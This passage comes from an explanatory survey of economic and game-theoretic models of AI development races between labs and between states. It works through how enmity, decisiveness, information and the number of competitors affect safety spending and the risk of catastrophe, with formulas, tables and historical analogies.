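With m and w at 1, a D of 1 cuts the capability share from 50 to 25 per cent, and a D of 10 cuts it to under 5 per cent. The share never reaches zero, because the ratio form rules out mutual disarmament. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a logit contest, which allows mutual disarmament, and find that a mutual pause can be in each state's own interest if a disaster would be harmful enough.

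### Whose safety counts

So far we have added the two labs' safety spending together. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists usually assumed contributions to a shared benefit add up this way, but that other rules are possible. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful party provides, while under a best-shot rule, the most careful party's effort protects everyone.

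With AI there is a further possibility. If the race ends when one lab deploys a powerful system, only the winner's precautions matter. Change the illustration so that the chance of survival is S/R for whichever lab wins, and set w = 1. Lab 1 now expects p₁S₁/R. Moving a unit into capability pays until m × p₂S₁ = G₁, and with identical labs this gives

G/R = m / (m + 2).

At m = 1, the labs put a third of their budgets into capability when only the winner's safety matters, compared with half when safety is pooled. They spend less on capability because each lab bears the full effect of its own safety cuts. Taking one unit out of safety lowers a lab's chance of surviving a victory by 1/R, compared with 1/(2R) under pooling, where the rival's spending supplies half of the protection.

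Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach the same result in a model of two states with a logit contest. The winner's precautions count for between half and all of the total, and the loser's make up the rest. The more the loser's precautions count, the less careful both states are. They argue that the loser's precautions often matter in real races because each side runs risky tests before the race is won, as the United States did in December 1957, when a satellite launch failed two months before one succeeded.

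So two people who agree about decisiveness and about how bad losing would be can still disagree about how much rivalry harms safety. Someone who expects a single decisive deployment should predict less crowding out than someone who thinks every lab's training runs and releases are dangerous in themselves.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of safety in an AI race belongs to the first camp. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, imagine n teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is

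c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference to the risk.

A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e measures enmity and has the same role as w in the illustration. At e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to another team's success.

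Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. When μ is small, teams have similar abilities, so a team can overtake most rivals by taking a bit more risk. A large μ spreads the teams out, and a team can then gain little by skimping on safety. Safety lowers a team's score, and this loss could stand for money, time or useful features that the team has to leave out. Unlike the labs in the illustration, the teams have no budget.

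Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three assumptions about what the teams know.

**No information.** No team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams therefore choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win improves its payoff by se on average, since the rival would have succeeded with probability s and left it with 1 − e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Setting seε/μ equal to ε/n gives

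s = μ / (en),

or full safety if that number is above 1.

**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. Capable teams can afford to be careful, because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams have to gamble. The equilibrium is

s = x / (en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability.

**Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. The most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ (delta) over the runner-up:

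s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.6, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. To get ahead, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. By losing, it expects 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it does not try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.24 it would expect from losing. The threat of being overtaken sets a limit on how careful the leader can be.

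The table shows the chance of a disaster that the formulas give, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might turn out to have.

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
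| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, just as a lower w does in the illustration. Enmity depends on how the winner's gains are shared, not only on hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as keeping the money, the effective enmity halves. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an initial enmity of 0.6 would then go from a safety of 0.5 to full safety.

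More teams usually make the race more dangerous. In the no-information case, a cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are, but with more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. In the private case, more teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, though this is little comfort because the risk was already small.

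Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know something. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, public knowledge of every team's capability is never safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own. At lower enmity it can be safer, as in the table's second row. With private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every other team must be weak too. With public knowledge, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who use a logit contest instead of assuming that the highest score always wins, find that public knowledge is more dangerous only when the contest is highly decisive.

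In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the state of AI research, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That assumption fits today's leading developers less well. Jensen and colleagues cite a series of experiments, the earliest from 2017, in which neural networks' performance improved with compute in a regular way. A lab that can use its supply of chips to forecast how well its next model will perform has some idea of its own capability.

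The model also predicts a shortfall in safety. A rule requiring full safety (s = 1) from every team would prevent the disaster and leave the order of the scores unchanged, so the same team would win. With two teams, public information, and e and μ both equal to 1, each team's expected payoff would rise from one sixth to one half. As in the illustration, though, the group loses nothing if everybody slows down together. The model leaves out patients waiting for a cure and rivals not bound by the rule.

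### Why careful players match reckless ones

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) makes the opposite assumption about whose safety counts. Several players each develop their own version of a risky technology and then compete with it. Each chooses a level x, where a higher x means fewer restrictions on the technology. For AI, x might be how much a system may do on its own. If any player's x reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers the catastrophe. This is a weakest-link problem, because the overall risk depends only on the player with the fewest restrictions.

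If F(x) is the chance that the critical level lies at or below x, player i expects

(1 − F(x<sub>max</sub>)) × π<sub>i</sub> × x<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> / Σx<sup>α</sup> − F(x<sub>max</sub>).

Here x<sub>max</sub> is the highest level anyone has chosen, and the fraction is the ratio form with decisiveness α. Each player loses 1 if the catastrophe happens. On that scale, π<sub>i</sub> is the value of victory to player i, and it can differ between players. Polborn illustrates the low end with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. In a 1956 memoir, Compton recalled hearing that a bomb might ignite the oceans and wrote that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. That view corresponds to a π of zero. During the project, however, Compton was willing to accept a risk of up to about three in a million.

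In any equilibrium without randomised choices, all the players choose the same x, however differently they value winning. If one player has more restrictions than another, loosening them a little would improve its odds of winning without adding to the risk, because the less restricted player already determines the risk. So the more careful player loosens its restrictions until they match the other player's, as long as it cares about winning at all. Anthropic similarly argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

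The result depends on the weakest-link assumption. In the illustration with pooled safety spending and m = 1, if one lab loses the whole prize when beaten and the other loses only half, the first puts 44 per cent of its budget into capability and the second 22 per cent. The second lab stays more careful because its extra safety spending still lowers the risk for both. Observed differences in caution between labs would therefore be evidence against Polborn's version of the problem, unless the labs also differ in some way the model leaves out.

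The model leaves out money. The only disadvantage of restrictions is that they weaken a player in the contest, so the model is more about rules and permissions than budgets. Polborn also considers a version in which raising x requires investment. Players who value winning about equally still choose the same level, but one who values winning much less may stay behind.

More than one common level of recklessness can be an equilibrium. Everyone choosing the maximum always is, since a player who held back alone would lose ground without making anybody safer. Lower levels can be equilibria too, provided that no player wants to exceed them. The player with the highest π is the most tempted to do so, and that player's preferences alone therefore determine which levels are possible. Replacing a moderate player with an even more cautious one leaves the possible levels unchanged. Polborn follows Hirshleifer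 in treating the safest equilibrium as the natural one for players to settle on, and notes that they would reach it if they moved one after another.

For a simple case in which the risk rises in proportion to x, Polborn derives the chance of a catastrophe in that safest equilibrium:

1 / (1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)),

where N is the number of players and π belongs to the keenest of them. Let π be 0.1, so that even this player regards the catastrophe as ten times as bad as winning is good. With two players and α = 3, the chance of a catastrophe is 7 per cent. With α = 30, when a player who is 10 per cent stronger wins about 95 per cent of the time, it is 42 per cent. A sufficiently decisive contest can thus overwhelm a strong aversion to disaster, provided that some player attaches some value to winning.

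In Polborn's model, going from two players to five reduces those risks from 7 to 4.5 per cent and from 42 to 32 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues mostly found the reverse in *Racing to the Precipice*, where more players made the outcome less safe. The models differ in what happens to a player who causes a disaster. In Armstrong's model, a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, which becomes less likely as teams join. In Polborn's, a player who goes further than the others endangers itself whether it wins or not, so adding rivals lowers its expected gain without lowering the harm it expects from a catastrophe. The gain falls because a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than one.

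Polborn proves this for values of π up to 1. At π = 1, a player would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and taking an even chance of the prize or the catastrophe, a gamble that Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse. Polborn also assumes that players choose their strength freely, whereas Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts resources towards speed. Whether merging two labs would make a race safer therefore depends on which assumption fits the industry.

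## Races between states

The players in *Racing to the Precipice* and in Polborn's model could be companies or countries. Other papers model governments racing for a technology that would bring military or political power. In most of these models there is no budget, and each state trades safety directly against its chance of winning. Cutting safety can then mean running fewer tests or deploying earlier, as well as spending less.

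### Trading safety for performance

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They keep the rules of *Racing to the Precipice*. A state's performance is its capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, minus its safety s. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

The best performer does not always win, however, because performance enters a logit contest that leaves room for luck. If p₁ is state 1's chance of winning, it expects

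s₁p₁ + (1 − w)s₂(1 − p₁),

where w is the cost of losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues call w enmity and give two reasons why it might be high. The rivals may be bitter enemies, or the technology may shift a great deal of power to whoever gets it. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. A slightly better tank, on the other hand, would not be worth a catastrophe even against a bitter enemy.

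Decisiveness, κ, determines how much a state improves its chance of winning by lowering its safety. Suppose two equally capable states are both fully careful and one of them lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent if κ is 2, and to 73 per cent if κ is 10. Only the winner's safety matters, so the cut adds a 5.5 per cent risk of disaster in the first case and 7.3 per cent in the second. The cut is much more attractive in the more decisive race because the gain in the chance of winning is 23 percentage points instead of 5, while the added risk is only slightly higher. Both states can see this, but if they cut safety by the same amount, their chances of winning stay equal.

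### What each state knows

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for the same three settings as Armstrong and colleagues. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. Both choose

s = μ / (2w[F(μ) − F(0)]),

or full safety if that number is above 1. F(c) is the chance that a state with capability c beats a randomly drawn rival that is equally careful. The difference F(μ) − F(0) is therefore the gap in winning chances between the strongest possible state and the weakest, and it grows with decisiveness. With μ and w both at 1, the risk of disaster is zero at κ = 2, 31 per cent at κ = 5 and 42 per cent at κ = 10. It approaches 50 per cent as luck disappears, which is the figure in Armstrong's model.

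When each state knows only its own capability, strong states are again careful, while weak ones take risks. In both settings, greater decisiveness always increases the risk, unless the risk is zero.

When both capabilities are public, the authors prove only that the most decisive races are riskier than the least decisive ones. In their simulations, risk climbs steeply with κ and then slips a little once κ passes 20. This third setting has no general formula, but the case of two equally capable states is simple. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by κε/4, and each such gain is worth ws. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if that state wins, which happens half the time. Setting κwsε/4 equal to ε/2 gives

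s = 2 / (κw),

again up to a maximum of 1. The table compares the risk of disaster in such a tie with the risk when one state's capability exceeds the other's by 0.5, calculated from the same payoffs.

| Decisiveness κ | Cost of losing w | Risk in a tie | Risk with a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 58% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

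Learning a rival's strength can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. In the first row, two states that learn they are equally strong both choose a safety level of 0.2. If they learn that one is stronger, the leader raises its safety to 0.49, because it will probably win anyway and would now lose more in a disaster. The laggard lowers its safety to 0.13, but it wins only a fifth of the time. If a common rule required full safety, each state's odds of winning either race would be the same as at any other equal level of safety, so all of the risk comes from safety that the states give up because of their rivalry.

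The third row shows the opposite pattern. At κ = 2 a laggard still has a fair chance of an upset, and because it has so much to lose, it cuts its safety to 0.78 while the leader stays at 1. A close race is therefore more dangerous than an uneven one when the race is decisive, but not always when luck matters a lot.

Whether public knowledge makes the race safer on average depends on how often the states turn out to be closely matched and how hard they then race. In simulations with w at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when κ is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. As luck becomes more important, evenly matched states that can see each other raise their safety quickly, because cutting safety now gains them less. Under private knowledge, the danger comes largely from weak states gambling against an unknown opponent,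 and these states respond more slowly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues for monitoring, because a leader with reliable evidence that its rival is far behind can go back to putting safety first.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues match a historical case to each combination of public or private knowledge with a small or large gap. Their example of a large gap under private knowledge is the race for intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to convince the Americans that they had lost the race. But he gave no proof, and the US Air Force, which privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles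 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

The space race is an example of a small gap between rivals that everyone could see. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed how far the Soviet programme had come. South Africa is an example of a small gap that was hidden from rivals. It built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and no rival sped up in response. Most states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and did not try to catch up.

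These cases fit the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to illustrate its four predictions and mostly show how fast states armed, not how much safety they gave up. The missile gap was imaginary, so the American build-up shows the effect of a mistaken belief about the rival. States may also have shown restraint under the treaty for other reasons, including the technology transfers that members received and the threat of retaliation against any state that broke out.

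Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their main example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was feasible. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 per cent of US national income by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test although Edward Teller had worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which made losing worse at about the same time as decisiveness rose, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated in this case. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear,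 which rivalry with Germany does not explain.

In one extension of the model, the harm of a disaster varies between states. Democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, an assumption taken from research on war casualties. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting by cutting some corners itself.

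### Leaders and frustrated laggards

A state in that model acts once and cannot wait to learn more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) extends the model over many periods. Each of two states has a level of technical knowledge, 1, 2 or 3, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, from level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a shared disaster. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works. The relative values of winning, losing and disaster are the same as before, with w below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

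Suppose a laggard at level 1 is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 60 per cent chance of losing without a disaster. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − w and a disaster is worth 0. If w is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.2 and deploying is worth 0.42, so the laggard deploys. If w is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8 and deploying is worth 0.78, so it waits.

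If the laggard reaches level 2, it can field something just as powerful as before, but because it understands the technology better, the risk of disaster might fall from 10 per cent to 1. Stafford and colleagues conclude that a tie is less dangerous than a gap when hostility is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of success. The leader may also take more risk when there is such a gap, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

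If hostility is only moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard holds back until it draws level. Both states then deploy, which makes a tie more dangerous than a gap. When hostility is very low, neither state deploys its technology until it is fully safe. A hostile laggard that starts far behind and steadily improves can therefore be harmless at first, reckless once it has a chance of winning, and calmer once it draws level. Roussel and colleagues likewise include the capability gap in their model, because a front-runner can pause without falling behind while a laggard is tempted to cut corners.

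This result seems to contradict Emery-Xu's model, in which close races are dangerous, but decisiveness explains much of the difference. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state's chance of making its technology work does not depend on how far ahead its rival is, so being behind does not by itself rule out success. This resembles the third row of the table above, where luck gave the laggard a real chance and the gap was riskier than the tie. Lowering w to 0.5 removed the danger there, just as lower hostility does for the frustrated laggard.

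Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, w is 0.3. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses it. Below about 17 per cent, both states always do. A safety advance that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the chance of a disaster over the whole race. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway and so gain from any improvement in its safety. In this model, rivalry can therefore prevent safety spending from reducing the overall risk, even if no safety budget shrinks.

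These findings describe the safest equilibrium, and real rivals may settle on a worse one. Both still hold in an extension where an accident harms only the state that caused it. Because knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the states do, the model addresses when they deploy but cannot show money moving from safety to capability.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice by each of two countries, which can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate and give less priority to reducing risk. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country will get AGI first. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added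 danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of coming first.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. If

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both would be better off if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it has the same structure as the choice between careful and fast for the two labs at the start. If c is larger, the game has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both accelerate. For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2, so that the left side equals 24.

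| One country's expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 74 | 54 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At c = 30, a country has no reason to accelerate alone, but it still accelerates if it expects its rival to. This holds however large the cost c becomes, because the model assumes that the first country to accelerate causes all the damage and the second adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations, and it strongly affects the result. If each accelerating country instead added half the cost, then at c = 60 a country facing an accelerating rival would get 6 by holding back and 0 by accelerating, so it would hold back even though it expected to lose the race.

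They also let the race run over many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Meanwhile the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. If each country must pick one pace and stick to it, both stay at the baseline when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is a country's return per round when both hold back and F its return when it alone accelerates. With c at 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, holding back has to earn about 1.6 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 14 more. Restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems near, since less ordinary income remains to be lost. Countries that can change pace may also punish a rival that speeds up by accelerating for good, and if AGI is distant enough this threat can keep both at the baseline.

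In this model, the threat grows when the winner's advantage A − B rises or when x falls, which makes the race more decisive. Either change can tip the countries from possible restraint into acceleration. Changes that don't cross a tipping point don't affect the countries' choices, because each country has only two options and can't choose to be slightly less safe.

### When rivals can sabotage each other

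States can respond to a threatening rival without racing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage could deter such bids much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attack. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

RAND published a more pessimistic model in June 2026. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the fastest economic growth, but sabotage is each side's dominant policy, so they sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and sudden "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might make possible. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

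Repetition works against restraint in Root's model, while in Abraham and colleagues' model it can support restraint. Conditions for cooperation against proliferation appear in Root's model only when it includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. The threat in Root's model comes from what a rival could do with a breakthrough, which makes losing worse. Sabotage and protection against it are mainly defence and contest spending, so they could draw resources from both safety and capability, but the model predicts cooperation rather than how states divide their budgets.

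Whether sabotage would work as a deterrent is disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, calls the basic threat of sabotage not credible. If so, a state can expect to finish a project its rival dislikes, and the earlier models' incentives to race apply again.

### The rivalry coefficient

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put hostility into one number. A state's security is

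U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where ψ (psi) is the rivalry coefficient. They assume that alignment work slows the growth of capability. From this they conclude that any positive ψ pushes states to cut alignment to the lowest level they can get away with, below what would be best for the world.

In this model, a state would cut alignment to the minimum even at ψ = 0, when it has no rival to fear, because the equation includes no harm from a disaster. A state cannot choose its rival's capability, so a higher ψ lowers its security without changing which of its own choices is best. A common rule would not necessarily help. If ψ is below 1, two states that maximise their combined security also want as much capability as possible. They agree to slow down only if ψ is above 1, when each unit of capability hurts the rival more than it helps its owner.

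Adding a disaster to the equation can give ψ the intended effect. If the disaster subtracts a fixed amount from security, ψ still changes nothing. But if it wipes out everything the state has, a more threatening rival leaves the state with less to protect and so less reason to be careful. In the other models, w reduces safety in the same way. Catalini and colleagues may well be right that rivalry erodes alignment, but in their equation they assume the low level of alignment rather than derive it from the rivalry.

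### Does one state win everything?

In all of these models except the last two, the race has a single finish that separates a winner from a loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues motivate theirs with President Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The think tank CNAS (2026) disputes this picture, arguing that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, which in some areas might prove unworkable or cost more than the alternatives. Abraham and colleagues add that a follower might profit from the leader's efforts, and that China may be focusing less on building the most advanced models than on spreading them through its economy. The military consequences are also debatable. In Perry World House's collection of expert papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps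 discusses how faster development could make the strategic balance more stable.

If the objection is correct, it greatly changes the models' predictions. In Emery-Xu's model, two tied states at κ = 10 face an 80 per cent risk of disaster if the loser forfeits everything, but both choose full safety if the loser keeps 80 per cent of the prize. In the RAND example with c = 10, raising the second country's payoff from 20 to 80 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium.

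People who expect a single winner reply that AGI, unlike earlier technologies, could do AI research, so a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. The case for a very high w depends heavily on this claim, which nobody can check in advance.

A second reply is that states act on what they believe they stand to lose, whether or not the prediction is true, as the Americans did over Soviet missiles. If two governments are convinced that the first to build AGI will rule the other, they will cut safety as the models predict, and they will have run that risk for very little if the winner then finds its power hard to use. The assumption is therefore easier to defend as a description of how some governments think than as a forecast. Evidence about how much the winner would really gain could also change how states behave before any of them wins.

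### Which threats reduce safety

The table shows whether safety rises or falls when one aspect of the threat increases. It has no row for a rival's resources because their effect depends on which state was ahead. Extra resources narrow the gap if the rival was behind and widen it if the rival was ahead.

| Model | What rises | What happens to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Hostility | Falls or stays the same |
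| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Decisiveness | Usually falls |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Closeness, when capabilities are public | Falls in a decisive race; can rise in a hostile race that depends on luck |
| Stafford and colleagues | Hostility | Falls or stays the same |
| Stafford and colleagues | Closeness | Rises if hostility is high and the laggard is capable; falls if either is moderate |
| Abraham and colleagues | Winner's advantage or decisiveness | Falls once the gain from racing exceeds the shared cost |
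| Root | Danger from a rival's breakthrough | No direct prediction; cooperation becomes harder |
| Catalini and colleagues | Hostility, as ψ | Falls according to the authors; unchanged according to their equation |

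## Races between labs

Most models of races between states don't include a budget to divide, but AI companies do have to divide one. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of what they call "doom", a catastrophe that strikes everyone whichever firm causes it.

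### One pool, more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. The simplified race below, which is not their model, illustrates how this can happen.

Each firm has an equal part of the pool. Firm i spends x<sub>i</sub> on speed, which sets its chance per year of reaching AGI, and the rest on safety. The first firm to get there ends the race. If all goes well, the winner gains 1 and the others gain nothing. With probability d, the winner's AGI brings doom instead, which costs every firm 1. That probability equals the share of the winner's resources that went into speed. If the firms discount the future at a rate r, firm i expects

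(x<sub>i</sub>(1 − d<sub>i</sub>) − Σx<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>) / (r + Σx<sub>j</sub>).

The first term is firm i's chance per year of winning safely. The sum in the numerator covers doom from any firm, including firm i. Dividing by the denominator accounts for how long everybody has to wait.

The table shows the share that each firm puts into speed, which is also the chance of doom once AGI arrives. It assumes that r is 5 per cent a year. If the firms spent all of the smaller pool on speed, AGI would arrive in 20 months on average.

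| Firms | Smaller pool | Pool ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |

A firm that speeds up brings AGI forward and also takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. A lone firm has no rivals to take from. If two firms are equally matched, each firm's rival has half the chance of winning, and if there are five, each firm's rivals together have four fifths. Each firm therefore has more to gain from speed when the chance of winning is split among more firms.

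The critical market size is the number of firms at which the firms themselves stop benefiting from AGI's arrival, which is three in the illustration. Each firm then has a one-in-three chance of winning, and a victory has a 75 per cent chance of being safe, so the expected gain is 0.25. The 25 per cent risk of doom exactly cancels that gain. With two firms and the smaller pool, AGI's arrival is worth 0.17 to each firm, and with five it is worth −0.13.

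Above the critical size, firms still race because their rivals are racing and a firm that leaves the market would suffer the catastrophe anyway, according to Dziuda in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). If one of the five firms quit, it would give up its chance of the prize but still face a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe when a rival succeeded.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of doom when there are fewer than three firms, the critical size, and raise it when there are more. With ten times the resources, AGI will come soon whatever any one firm does, so each firm cares less about how its own choices affect the date. Two firms would like AGI to come early because it is worth something to them. They now have less reason to hurry, and the risk falls from 22 to 20 per cent. Five firms would rather it came late,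 so they have less reason to hold back. Three firms don't mind when it comes, so the risk stays the same.

Whether a growing compute budget makes the industry safer therefore depends on which side of the critical size it is on, which is hard to know. If each firm's loss from doom were ten times the value of the prize, the critical size in the illustration would drop from three to just over two.

### What a month of delay is worth

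In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab that speeds up takes compute from its customers, and safety's share stays at 5 per cent. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe could happen. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>, so an H of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance. Arriving a month later gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes the world to the models already in use for another month. When labs put half their compute into capability research, the extra learning lowers H by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026. Gan calls the net reduction, 0.083 after rounding or 8.3 per cent a month, the value of a month, V. In the baseline,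 V shrinks as labs slow down, so a lab keeps slowing only until V falls to the lab's hurdle, the level at which another month of delay is no longer worthwhile.

A lab's expected payoff is

e<sup>−H̄</sup> × e<sup>−rT</sup> × (Πp + B).

H̄ is the average hazard across the N labs, since a catastrophe at any one ruins them all. T is the date at which the lab finishes, r the monthly discount rate and Π the commercial prize. B is the part of its value that the lab keeps whoever wins. The lab's chance of winning the prize, p, follows a logit contest over finishing dates. The prize's share of everything at stake is π = Π / (Π + NB).

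Suppose that the labs are level and one of them speeds up enough to finish a month sooner. Its payoff changes in three ways:

1. Its own hazard rises by V. The average across the labs rises by only V/N, so its payoff falls by the fraction V/N.
2. It collects a month earlier, which raises its payoff by the fraction r.
3. Its chance of the prize rises by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying by Π and dividing by what the lab already expects, Π/N + B, gives a rise of κ(N − 1)π/N.

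The lab has no reason to change speed when the loss equals the two gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle,

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the labs move together. If they all finish a month sooner, the average hazard rises by the full V and no lab gains on another, so the hurdle is only r.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The first term of the racing hurdle is then 0.75 per cent. Of that, 0.25 points are ordinary discounting, which would also apply under a common rule. The other 0.50 points are the hazard externality, which arises because each lab takes into account only a third of the danger its speed creates. The contest term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. The two terms add up to 8.3 per cent, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

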